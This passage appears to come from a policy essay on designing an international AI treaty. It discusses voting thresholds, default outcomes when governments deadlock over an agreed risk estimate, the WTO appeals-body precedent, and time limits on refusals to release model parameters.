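An integrator can produce a figure even when experts disagree, but states may refuse to adopt it. If a council of 20 governments needs 15 votes to adopt an estimate, any six can block it. If a system cannot be released without an agreed estimate, six worried governments can stop the release by rejecting every figure. If it can be released without one, six governments that favour the developer can use the same tactic to allow the release.

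The default also affects how hard each side tries to agree, because a government that gets what it wants from a deadlock has little reason to compromise. The treaty must therefore assign the burden of proof by specifying which side is disadvantaged if the probability remains unknown.

One solution is to adopt the integrator's estimate unless a large majority rejects it. Under a stronger version of this rule, World Trade Organization rulings take effect unless every member agrees to reject them. But the United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. An AI treaty would need a way to fill vacancies without unanimous consent, or a government could stop the arbiter from working before it produced an unwelcome estimate.

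The last agreed estimate could also stay in force until members adopted a new one. That would work if little had changed, but relying on the old estimate would be dangerous if a new system were much more capable than those it covered. The arbiter would therefore need the power to declare an estimate out of date.

There is a good case for refusing the release of a model's parameters by default, because the authority can later reverse a refusal but nobody can recall released copies. The case is weaker for a monitored service that the developer can switch off, or when countries outside the treaty would release an equally dangerous system anyway. A refusal could expire after, say, six months unless the authority had by then published its reasons and the evidence that would change its mind. The treaty would still have to specify which side prevails at the deadline. If the refusal lapsed automatically,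 the developer's supporters could simply wait for it to expire. If members could renew it without a majority, the worried governments could keep a temporary refusal in place indefinitely.
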